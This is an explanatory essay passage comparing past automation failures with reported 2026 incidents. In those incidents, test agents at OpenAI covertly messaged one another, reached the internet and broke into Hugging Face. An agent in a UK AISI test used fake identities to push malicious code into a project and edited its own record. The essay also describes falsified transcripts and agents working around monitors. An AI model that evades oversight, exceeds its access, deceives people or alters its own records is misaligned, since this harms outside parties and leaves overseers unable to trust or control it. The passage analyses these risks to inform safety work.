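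That distance is smallest in computer networks. An AI agent can write a program, run it and send the result to another machine without anyone approving each step. The agent may also be able to reach more computers than the designers intended, because it may have access to any computer that its own network can reach.

### Accidents and wrong goals

Many researchers worry that a capable AI system could pursue a goal its makers did not intend and work around their attempts to correct it. NORAD's faulty chip and Knight's router did not pursue goals, and no other case here involved such a system, so these cases cannot show how likely that danger is.

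An accident can be as destructive as an AI pursuing a wrong goal. An argument based on accidents therefore gives a reason to limit what AI can control, but it does not give a reason to think that AI will resist those limits.

The two kinds of failure are not entirely distinct. In 2010, the fund company's program followed its instructions in a way that hurt the company. But it did not search for other ways to sell its contracts, as an AI agent with the same task might.

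### Cases chosen because they are dramatic

A handful of famous failures cannot show how often such systems fail. Writers choose them because they make good stories and overlook the thousands of routine detections that frightened no one.

This bias does not defeat the argument, because one genuine case is enough to prove that something can happen. The record leaves out failures as well as successes, because official files are incomplete and a trading firm has little reason to publicise a fault it caught in time. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than the famous cases suggest.

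### What five safe alarms prove

The absence of a nuclear war does not prove that the safeguards work. The five American threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 all ended without a launch, but that is a very small sample.

Suppose each alarm had the same chance, *p*, of leading to disaster, and that the alarms were independent. The chance that one alarm ends safely is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all five do is (1 − *p*)⁵. To find the largest *p* that is compatible with five safe outcomes at 95 per cent confidence, set that chance equal to 5 per cent:

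- (1 − *p*)⁵ = 0.05
- 1 − *p* = 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55
- *p* ≈ 0.45

If the chance of disaster had been higher than 45 per cent per alarm, five safe outcomes in a row would have happened less than one time in twenty. Five safe outcomes are compatible with any lower chance, including zero.

| Chance of disaster per alarm | Chance that all five alarms end safely |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 95% |
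| 10% | 59% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 45% | 5% |

The five outcomes are some evidence that the risk is low. Someone who at first thought a risk of 1 per cent and a risk of 20 per cent equally likely should now think 1 per cent about three times as likely as 20 per cent. But it would take 299 safe alarms to lower the upper limit to 1 per cent.

The alarms were not really independent either. The same chip caused those of 3 and 6 June 1980, and officers already suspected the computer by the time of the second. Counting the two as one alarm raises the limit to 53 per cent. None of the five came during a crisis as severe as the one over Cuba in 1962, and in such a crisis officers and their leaders might have behaved differently. The record is also biased however the alarms are counted, because far fewer people would be left to study an alarm that had led to all-out nuclear war.

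How the alarms ended is better evidence. Officers doubted the most alarming ones almost at once, which suggests the risk was far below 45 per cent. But even a small risk from each alarm adds up. If a serious alarm occurred once a year and each had a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 50 years would be about 39 per cent.

### The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

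In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI described the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In a separate study, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning. Two of these researchers work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

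OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, and had left out some of the safeguards it uses for the public versions. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible. On 8 July some agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and agents also reached the internet. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the next few days. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July and obtained a limited amount of private data.

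The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI describes their attempts to look up solutions as a primary cause of the attack, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. In either case the attack was pointless, because most of the agents already had an answer that the scorer would have accepted. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

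OpenAI missed several earlier signs. In late May one of its teams saw an agent leaving messages and using the internet without permission, but the managers who handled a related outage in early July did not know that the agents were communicating. They repaired the service the agents had used, which happened to erase the messages, and let the tests resume. OpenAI also had software that monitored its models' written reasoning but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in. Knight's automatic limits had a similar gap in 2012.

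Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, eight days after the attack began, and by then agents had also gained control of part of its research network. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned they had already been cancelled.

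The attack on Hugging Face had wound down by then. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not find out why, so it is unclear how much any safeguard helped. OpenAI began stopping the remaining tests on 19 July.

### Fake identities in a British test

Later that month the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a smaller incident. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a cyber security challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. This implies that about one in five of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included such an action.

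In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a publicly used open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

On the morning of 28 July, about three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the margin had been narrow and had depended on "human vigilance" rather than a reliable technical barrier.

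AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so they had not escaped from anything. Errors in some of the instructions also made the task look impossible by legitimate means. AISI cannot tell how far the agents believed that the people they were deceiving were real.

The two incidents support the worry that an agent that is very good at a task can still be very poor at judging where the task ends. Neither shows that weak AI can cause great harm; the agents at OpenAI found security flaws that nobody had known about, which takes considerable skill.

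### Systems that adapt to being stopped

The old systems did not adapt when people stopped them. People had to find the right part to switch off, but once they did, it stayed off. After NORAD switched to a backup computer in June 1980, the faulty chip could not send its false data by another route. Once Knight's router stopped sending orders, there was no danger of further wrong trades.

The agents of 2026 worked around obstacles. At OpenAI, they had set up a new message board by 8 July, the day the company recorded its repairs as complete. At AISI, when someone publicly challenged the agent's malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

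A safeguard provides less protection against an agent that can vary its attempts than against a fixed fault. Suppose a barrier stops 99 of every 100 different attempts. A fault that makes the same attempt every time will probably never get through. An agent that tries 100 different ways, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of success, has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. If it shares what it learns with hundreds of other agents, none of them has to start from the beginning.

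Adaptation can also damage the evidence that investigators rely on. Knight's trading records reliably showed what its router had done. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts examined, making it appear that the agents had run a different command. All the examples were small, but an agent that can alter its own record weakens any safeguard that depends on someone reading it.

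The agents worked around barriers to their tasks, but neither OpenAI nor AISI reports that any agent kept itself running after staff ended its run, so these cases do not show that the agents could not be stopped. Many agents also behaved well. Some of OpenAI's agents read the messages, recognised the attack as unethical and refused to join. OpenAI later found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test when it used the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT. That is encouraging for ordinary users, but companies will keep testing and training models without all of those protections.

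The evidence has limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on often unreliable AI tools to read more than a thousand long transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. GAO and the SEC, which investigated the older cases, were in a stronger position because they had official powers and did not depend on an invitation.

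### The pauses that followed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company did smaller runs to check its safeguards. AISI stopped all related tests and disabled internal access to the most capable models. It now plans to monitor tests as they run and to require a specific reason before giving agents internet access.

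OpenAI also adopted a rule that staff should pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of its most severe alerts is false. Thirty minutes of trading would still have cost Knight about $300 million, but such a limit would probably have made a large difference to an attack that lasted for days.

The rule works only if an alert sounds and the staff treat it as severe. In May, the people who saw the first signs did not stop the training. OpenAI wants severe alerts to eventually shut agents down automatically. That would remove the delay, but the system would have to detect tactics its designers had not foreseen.
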